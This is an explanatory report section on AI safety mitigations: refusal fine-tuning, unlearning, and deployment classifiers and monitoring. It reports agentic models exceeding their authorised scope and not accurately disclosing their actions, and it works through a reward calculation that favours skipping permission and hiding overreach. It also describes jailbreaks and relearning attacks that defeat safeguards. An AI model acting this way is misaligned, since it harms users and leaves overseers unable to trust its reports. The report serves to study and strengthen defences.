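Some researchers conclude that developers should not rely on fine-tuning for good behaviour as a hard limit. *Position* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which often depends on preferences and context, from capability control, which should hold even when someone tries to get round it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives data filtering, unlearning and distillation (training a model on another model's output) as examples of limiting capabilities, but does not include preference training. Developers can also use fine-tuning to remove knowledge, but that is a form of unlearning.

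The low durability of these measures matters less for some risks than for others. An attacker who wants weapons knowledge has a reason to remove a model's refusals, but an employer who uses a model to sort applications usually has no reason to make it more biased. Training that reduces bias can therefore still help, even though someone could undo it.

### What the surveyed experts thought

The 76 experts surveyed in 2024 were fairly sceptical of harmlessness training. The table shows how many agreed that it would effectively reduce each risk, with the share who strongly agreed in brackets. Adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks, was a separate survey item.

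| Risk | Harmlessness training | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical sectors | 37% (7%) | 64% (30%) |
| Harm to democratic processes | 37% (11%) | 45% (20%) |
| CBRN weapons | 46% (11%) | 68% (33%) |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 51% (22%) | 54% (21%) |

Harmlessness training did best on bias. It tied with unlearning for the lowest agreement of all 27 measures on risks to critical sectors, and with the registration of large training runs for the lowest agreement on CBRN weapons.

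This pattern fits the experts' objection that such training only masks a model's abilities, since masking matters less for bias than for weapons. The fine-tuning results of 2025 and 2026 support the objection. However, the early RLHF results showed no significant improvement on bias tests, so the experts' relative optimism about bias has less support than their doubts about weapons.

The higher ratings for adversarial robustness make sense for weapons and infrastructure, where the main worry is a determined attacker. The lead almost disappears for bias, where most harm is unintended. However, these ratings compare a result, robustness, with a method, harmlessness training, so experts may have agreed that a robust model would be safer while doubting that anyone could build one. The survey also assumed good execution, which leaves out much of the difficulty that Nasr and colleagues found.

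These ratings do not contradict Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, in which 96 percent of respondents agreed that AI labs should use state-of-the-art alignment techniques. Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should adopt the techniques, not how much effect they would have.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The 2024 surveys covered models that mainly answered questions. OpenAI's Astra models of 2026 also work as agents, which plan a task, use software tools and carry out many steps without help. An agent can cause harm even when nobody requests anything harmful, for example by entering a system without the user's authorisation.

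Tests of this behaviour gave conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products.

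The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was given fewer tests. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. A greater ability to complete attacks may also explain part of the increase. Even so, a perfect score on one test of staying within limits did not carry over to another. ALLAI had pointed to this weakness in 2024, writing that fine-tuning becomes less effective as models become more general, because training data can't cover every relevant situation.

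OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions. It had also done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

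The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before completing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

A calculation shows how training for persistence could have this effect. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for finishing a task and loses 2 if the grader notices that it exceeded its authority. If it always stops to ask permission, it finishes 70 percent of its tasks and averages 0.7 points. If it never asks, it finishes them all and averages 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that the grader notices. Never asking therefore scores higher on average when p is below 15 percent. An incomplete report lowers p, so the same reward would also encourage the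 agent to leave things out. The two faults could arise together in this way, though OpenAI has not said that this is what happened.

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after scrapping an earlier release (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to know whether its good scores would hold in ordinary use.

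## Unlearning of harmful capabilities

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's parameters, and unlearning aims to remove it. If it worked reliably, a provider that found a gap in its data filter could fix the finished model instead of training a new one.

### From personal data to dangerous abilities

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. People in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has memorised it. Retraining the model without the record would solve the problem but is very expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper changes that would leave a model as if it had never seen the data.

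In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the company knows which records it must remove. It has no such list for a dangerous ability. A model that has lost one route to a toxic chemical may also reconstruct that route from the ordinary chemistry it retains, whereas nobody can work out a phone number from other facts about its owner.

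To remove an ability, researchers give the model examples of it and hope the unlearning spreads to related material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that these examples need not come from the model's training data.

Unlearning can remove information from a model's parameters, so that the model would have to be taught it again, or only suppress it. Suppressed information stays in the parameters but the model does not express it, and a small change to the parameters can uncover it. Researchers distinguish removal from suppression by how fast the knowledge returns.

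### The standard method

Most methods fine-tune the model on two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the hazardous knowledge, and the retain set contains ordinary text that the model should handle as well as before. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles hazardous text normally. The retain loss is high when the model's handling of ordinary text has changed or worsened. The developer chooses the number α to set how much weight training gives to avoiding that damage. Suppose a change to the parameters would lower the forget loss by 10 and raise the retain loss by 0.2. With α at 20, the total loss falls by 6 and training makes the change, but with α at 100, the total rises by 10 and training avoids it.

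The simplest version of unlearning trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. Another makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next token whenever it reads hazardous text.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that later studies most often use for comparison, changes what happens inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless target, so that the later layers have little to work with. For ordinary text, it holds the activations near their original values:

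forget loss = average of ‖new activations − target‖² on hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² on ordinary text

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues describe the target as a random direction. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the paper that later work cites for RMU, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a version with a more deliberate target. They compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a topic such as bioterrorism, and pushed the model's activations towards the novice ones. They found that changing the parameters in three layers was enough, which saved memory.

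### What the first results showed

Li and colleagues also built the WMDP test, which O'Brien's team later used to evaluate data filtering. It has 4,157 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Li's team tried their method on two open-weight models and used MMLU to check whether it damaged general knowledge.

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
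|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to chance, with a small loss of general knowledge. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them lowered the biology score by only 6 points and the MMLU score by 13.

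The effect also extended to questions outside the public test. The team had withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

But the averages don't show that scores dropped sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material. The models kept their knowledge of college biology and computer science. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave the method little help in separating hazardous virology from introductory virology. A retain set of ordinary biology might have helped more, but Li and colleagues found that the method worked best when the text to be retained had little in common with the text to be unlearned. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of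 general ability.

They also looked for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated jailbreak that had extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. These results were encouraging, but the jailbreak test used only one question from each subject, and nobody had yet tried to train the knowledge back in.

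### Why a fall to chance does not prove removal

A four-option test makes the model choose one of the options, even if it would otherwise respond differently. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4 percent of the time, and a model treated with RMU chose it 62.5 percent of the time. The treated model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned to avoid the subject.

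Asking a model each question only once is also a weak test of unlearning. According to *Leak@k*, unlearned models still reveal material they were trained to forget when someone samples many answers. If a model answers correctly in 2 percent of its attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. The user would still have to recognise the correct answer, which is easier for computer code than for a laboratory method because the user can run the code.

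The WMDP questions may not match what the researchers tried to remove. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether distinctive words from the correct answers appeared anywhere in the benchmark's forget set. It found them for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could forget everything in the cybersecurity texts and still answer many of the questions using knowledge from other sources. A method that lowers the model's score to chance may have done so by damaging a much wider area of knowledge.

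Retraining gives clearer evidence of whether knowledge has been removed. The tester splits the facts to be forgotten into two groups, A and B, so that knowing one does not help with the other. After the model has unlearned both, the tester retrains it briefly on group A and tests it on group B. Any large gain on B must come from knowledge that was still in the model. The scores here are invented.

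| Model | Score on group B | Lead over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65% | 40 points |
| After unlearning | 27% | 2 points |
| After unlearning and brief retraining on group A | 61% | 36 points |
| Never taught either group, same brief retraining | 29% | 4 points |

Unlearning lowered the score by 38 points, and retraining restored 34 of them, or 89 percent. The control in the last row, a model never trained on the facts, gains only a little from retraining, perhaps from practice with the question format, so such practice cannot explain the 34-point recovery.

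### How much knowledge comes back

Real results are similar to the invented ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88 percent of the lost knowledge returned after this kind of retraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) summarises work by Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on as few as 10 examples unrelated to the hazardous subject and found that most of the hazardous ability came back. This is an even stronger sign that the knowledge had only been suppressed, because ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning.

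The scoring method also affects these results. Testers can take the model's answer to be either the letter (A to D) or the full answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning restored the original score when testers used letters, but similar fine-tuning did not when they used answer texts. Some of the reported recovery may therefore be a recovered skill at multiple-choice tests.

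That doubt does not apply to a comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which used no multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used different methods to remove biology. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which biology had not been removed.

| How the researchers took out biology | Fine-tuning steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
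|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology to removable parameters | 350 | 92 million |

Thirteen million tokens is far more than ten examples, but the goal was also harder, because the model had to predict text on a whole subject as well as before. RMU gave about one-seventh as much protection as strict filtering. Even the best methods in the table only delay someone who has the model's parameters and enough text on the subject.

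Unlearning can also worsen answers to harmless requests. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a failure in which words from the forget set act as triggers, so that a harmless question containing one of them gets a bad answer. For example, a nurse who names a virus while asking about hand-washing might get nonsense. Barez and colleagues add that unlearning can interfere with a model's other safety measures, and that performance losses may add up when a provider combines several techniques.

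Researchers continue to propose new methods, and many still use the original test. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, and slightly higher MMLU scores. This is an improvement in precision, but a lower WMDP score cannot show whether the new method removes knowledge or only suppresses it.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why suppression is so common. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical, which is the best result any output-based method could achieve. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, because its parameters still held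 much of what it knew.

A new model that started with random parameters and was trained to imitate the same English-only model did not have this weakness, and relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This kind of distillation passes on only what shows in the first model's outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a new model. The new model resisted relearning far better than the suppressed one, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

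Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computing power. To reduce the cost, the researchers damaged the suppressed model instead of starting again, and then repaired it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, the old model stays intact, including its hidden knowledge. As α rises, less of that knowledge remains and the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation of full retraining, and it required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

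Those figures come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication and division. The method also slowed relearning of the WMDP material in a commercial-style model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 percent of its original training data. A large provider could afford a longer repair. Many providers already distil their big models into cheaper ones, and applying unlearning to the big model first would add little to the cost.

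### Confining the knowledge during training

Rathi and Radford, who tested the filtering of single tokens, note that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove specific knowledge precisely. A provider can change that by deciding before training where hazardous knowledge will go. *Beyond Data Filtering* reserves a small part of the model for it. In the Wikipedia experiment, this part consisted of one of 32 attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. Training on text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved part. During training on text labelled as safe, that part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

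This has an advantage over filtering when the labels are wrong. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, training on hazardous texts that the labelling missed mostly changes that part as well. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. With a filter that missed the same texts, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The method also slowed the learning of everything else, as if about 5 percent of the computation had been wasted.

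*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers, from the company AE Studio and Anthropic, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Because a provider can switch each module on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. For example, the provider could give a hospital laboratory a version with virology but not cybersecurity, and give the public a version without either.

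With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. It also resisted retraining about as well as that model, and much better than one that had unlearned the subject after training. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module made a bigger difference as size increased, which is promising for much larger models.

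The retraining test was mild, however. The attacker had about half a million tokens on each subject, far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data could partly recover the capabilities, even from filtered models. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect sign of whether a model could help with an attack. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says that none of the company's production models use the method. It adds that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

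### What the surveyed experts wrote

Most of this evidence did not exist when the 76 experts answered in 2024. The questionnaire described unlearning as removing specific harmful capabilities, such as pathogen design. Many of the written comments were sceptical. According to Uuk and colleagues, several experts called the techniques poorly understood, at an early stage and possibly not robust in the long term. Several also expected unlearning to leave gaps in the model's knowledge or reduce its general performance.

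Several experts thought that unlearning could work better for concrete dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks, where a developer can specify what knowledge to remove. Many doubted that it could do much about bias or harm to democracy. Later work supports this distinction for biology. It offers less support for using unlearning against cyberattacks, because the relevant knowledge is spread across ordinary programming and defenders need it too. A minority saw other benefits, such as legal compliance. Some experts wanted regulators to judge outcomes instead of prescribing a technique, which looks wise now that the most robust methods work quite differently from those of 2024.

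The feasibility ratings look more optimistic than the comments. Only 8 percent of the experts (about six people) marked unlearning as "not feasible", but this was the second-highest share among the 27 measures, after know-your-customer checks at 9 percent. Uuk and colleagues infer from such figures that more than nine in ten experts considered each measure feasible. But the other 92 percent includes anyone who answered "I don't know" or disagreed that unlearning would reduce risk. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on the feasibility of any measure, and those who discussed unlearning questioned its feasibility.

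The survey defined feasibility by the maturity of the science, so the six experts were probably right about the methods of 2024, which a little fine-tuning could undo. Others may have rated a version of unlearning that nobody knew how to build, because they were told to assume good execution. Distillation and removable modules have since come much closer to that version, though only in small models and mostly with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

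### When the provider keeps the parameters

All the retraining attacks require changing the model's parameters. Users can do this with an open-weight model, so unlearning after training offers little protection there. Li and colleagues argued for unlearning in models behind an interface, which users cannot retrain unless the provider sells that service. If it does, the provider can apply unlearning again before the customer uses the retrained model.

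In that setting, suppression may be useful because a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals would still reach a model that performs poorly on the subject. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of dangerous requests and an unlearned model gives a useful answer to 30 percent of those it receives. If the two failures were independent, 1.5 percent of the requests would succeed. The real figure would probably be higher, since the same unusual wording may defeat both safeguards. Researchers have extracted supposedly removed knowledge using only jailbreaks and rephrased questions.

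Li and colleagues suggest serving the original model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, so that unlearning does less harm to legitimate work. The provider must then check who those users are and protect a second, more dangerous set of parameters from theft.

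## Filters, restrictions and monitoring at deployment

A provider that keeps a model's parameters on its own servers can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also decide who gets an account, which tools the model may use and when to end a user's access.

### One request through a guarded service

Suppose a man asks a commercial chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium in bulk. Services use different checks, but a well-guarded one might handle his request as follows.

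The provider has already checked the man's account. It may ask for only an email address and a payment card to use an ordinary chatbot, but for proof of identity and an employer's name to use a version with fewer limits. The man has an ordinary account, so his request goes through the full set of filters.

An input classifier reads the man's message and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the message before it reaches the model. He has presented his question as part of a home-brewing project, and the score stays just below the threshold.

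The model may still refuse, because its developer has fine-tuned it to turn down such requests. If it begins to answer, an output classifier checks the text as the model writes it and can stop the answer before it is complete. This catches some requests that looked innocent, because instructions that would help the user are usually recognizable in the output, however the user worded the question.

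The service also records the exchange and the scores. Software can then flag accounts with many blocked or borderline requests for staff to review, and the provider can suspend the user or train its classifiers on the trick the user tried. Review comes too late to stop the first answer, but it can stop later ones when someone needs help with many steps. However, the provider stores private conversations, and some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues raised concerns about privacy and data protection.

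### False alarms among a million requests

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 43 is harmful.

The table shows the same calculation for two other false-alarm rates. The three rates are close to the refusal rates Anthropic has reported for successive versions of its filter.

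| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 440,000 | 95 | 1 in 4,600 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 95 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 1 in 6 |

Whether 4,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the service responds to a flag. If it only declines to answer, most users will be mildly annoyed and rephrase the question. But suspending every flagged account could punish about 42 innocent people for each guilty one.

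Several flags on one account are much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If false alarms were random, a harmless user who sent 50 requests would have about a 1 in 900 chance of three or more flags. Someone who sent three harmful requests would get three flags 86 percent of the time (0.95³). In practice, false alarms cluster on some users. A toxicologist may set off the filter all day, so someone has to look at the account before acting on the flags.

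### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of such a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that the company trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals.

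A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each item on the list. The researchers then had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests to reduce false alarms. As with Constitutional AI, a developer can edit the list to cover a new danger and generate new examples.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, so users can read the answer while the model is still writing it.

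The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly all questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong. If a process had ten steps that each needed a detailed answer, and an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting one at each step, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues based the 60 percent figure on their most successful tester. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook. The first assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next.

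Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model guarded by a classifier to answer ten forbidden questions with one method. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product useless. One apparent success came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so the protection also depends on how quickly the surrounding software acts.

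Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. A similar version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

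Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a public challenge in February 2025. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a model protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which an attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared. The challenge therefore tested the classifiers without the monitoring that would normally back them up.

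### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers shared a weakness because one checked only the request and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Such attacks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent and 32 percent, respectively. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the quality of answers less.

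The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but took 50 percent more compute to run, so they reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a better one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar filters for Google's model, traces cascades back to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

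In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the activations inside the guarded model and combines them into one score:

probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability, as it does in a reward model. The researchers average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one suspicious word doesn't stop an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which combines its own score with the probe's.

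The table compares the versions. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Added computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
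| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the system in the first row added about as much cost as the 2025 version, the one in the last row adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. That low cost and the low refusal rate remove much of the practical case against such filters.

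The gain in robustness is less certain. The last row is based on a single weakness, which a red-teamer found after 30 hours, and attacks totaled about 1,736 hours. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The difference from the two middle systems could easily be due to chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

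Paid red-teamers may also be less capable than the best attackers. Those who attacked the two-stage cascade found no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

### When layers fail together

Providers combine filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three layers miss 10, 20 and 30 percent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

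0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first layer lets through 100, the second lets through 20 of those, and the third lets through 6.

But the layers may fail on the same requests. If the 100 that the first layer misses are all written in a code that none of the layers can decode, all 100 get through, or 10 percent. The combined rate can't be higher than this, because the best layer still stops the other 900. The layers' separate error rates are therefore not enough to determine whether the three together would let through 6 requests or 100.

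Sharma and colleagues tested real layers in combination by replaying a sample of their red-teamers' attempts. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16 percent of them, probably because many participants had distorted their questions to get past the filters. Refusal training reduced this to 14 percent, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past the model's refusals, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. Each layer's measured effect depends on which layers were already in place, so adding them in a different order would give different figures.

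Layers are more likely to make the same mistakes if they are built alike. Cunningham and colleagues had several classifiers, including a probe, score the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two separate classifiers, even though the probe used far less compute.

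An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.6 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring helps because dozens of blocked requests from one account are easy to notice. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the attempts over many accounts, which is one reason to check who opens accounts.

### Independent tests

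Anthropic's employees designed and reported the tests above. The UK AI Security Institute, which attacks the safeguards of several companies, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed has increased, however. The institute's experts tried to get two systems, released six months apart, to answer requests for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method for the first system, but more than 7 hours and a new method for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

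Progress has been fastest where companies have put in the most work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, contrasts about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. In some cases the institute needed no jailbreak because the system answered without one. More capable models were not reliably better protected, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack.

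In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. The tests covered cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

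| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found for $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found for $14,200 |

The two models with zeros may still be insecure, because FAR.AI used only known techniques, and the AI Security Institute had needed a new one to defeat the stronger system in its own comparison. The results for the other two models are firmer, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards with its results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes this standard as consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. If so, the two weaker models lacked protection that was available at the time.

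An attacker refused by one service can move to another. If several models are capable enough to help with an attack, one provider's excellent filter mostly protects that provider. A regulator concerned with total risk may achieve more by improving the weakest of these services than by improving the strongest.

Testers still count jailbreaks in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports on the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The scale gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for the ability it adds beyond existing tools, the range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new cannot rank as severe. The forum is taking comments until 21 December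 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### Weapons instructions and bias

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so it works best when a single exchange contains the harm. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous on its own, specialists can describe what one looks like, and few people have a legitimate reason to ask for it. The AI Security Institute suggests that such subjects are easier to defend because a strict filter blocks little useful work. Cyberattacks are harder to filter because a company looking for flaws in its own software may ask the same questions as an attacker.

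Bias often can't be seen in a single answer. Suppose a model writes references for 100 men and 100 women who are equally good at their jobs, and it calls 60 of the men natural leaders but only 30 of the women. A filter can block slurs, but it would let all of these letters through because each one is complimentary. The bias shows only when someone compares the letters as a group, and the provider may not know which letters to compare.

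Political manipulation raises a similar problem. Ten thousand letters to newspapers under invented names are harmful, even though each one would be harmless alone and may read like an ordinary citizen's opinion. A filter on single messages would miss the volume, but monitoring the account's activity could reveal it.

Among experts surveyed in 2024, agreement rates for input and output filtering ranged from 51 to 84 percent, depending on the risk. Of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities, filtering was the only technical one. Several experts thought it could work for CBRN weapons and cybersecurity risks, where harmful content is easier to define, but many doubted that it would do much about bias or threats to democratic processes.

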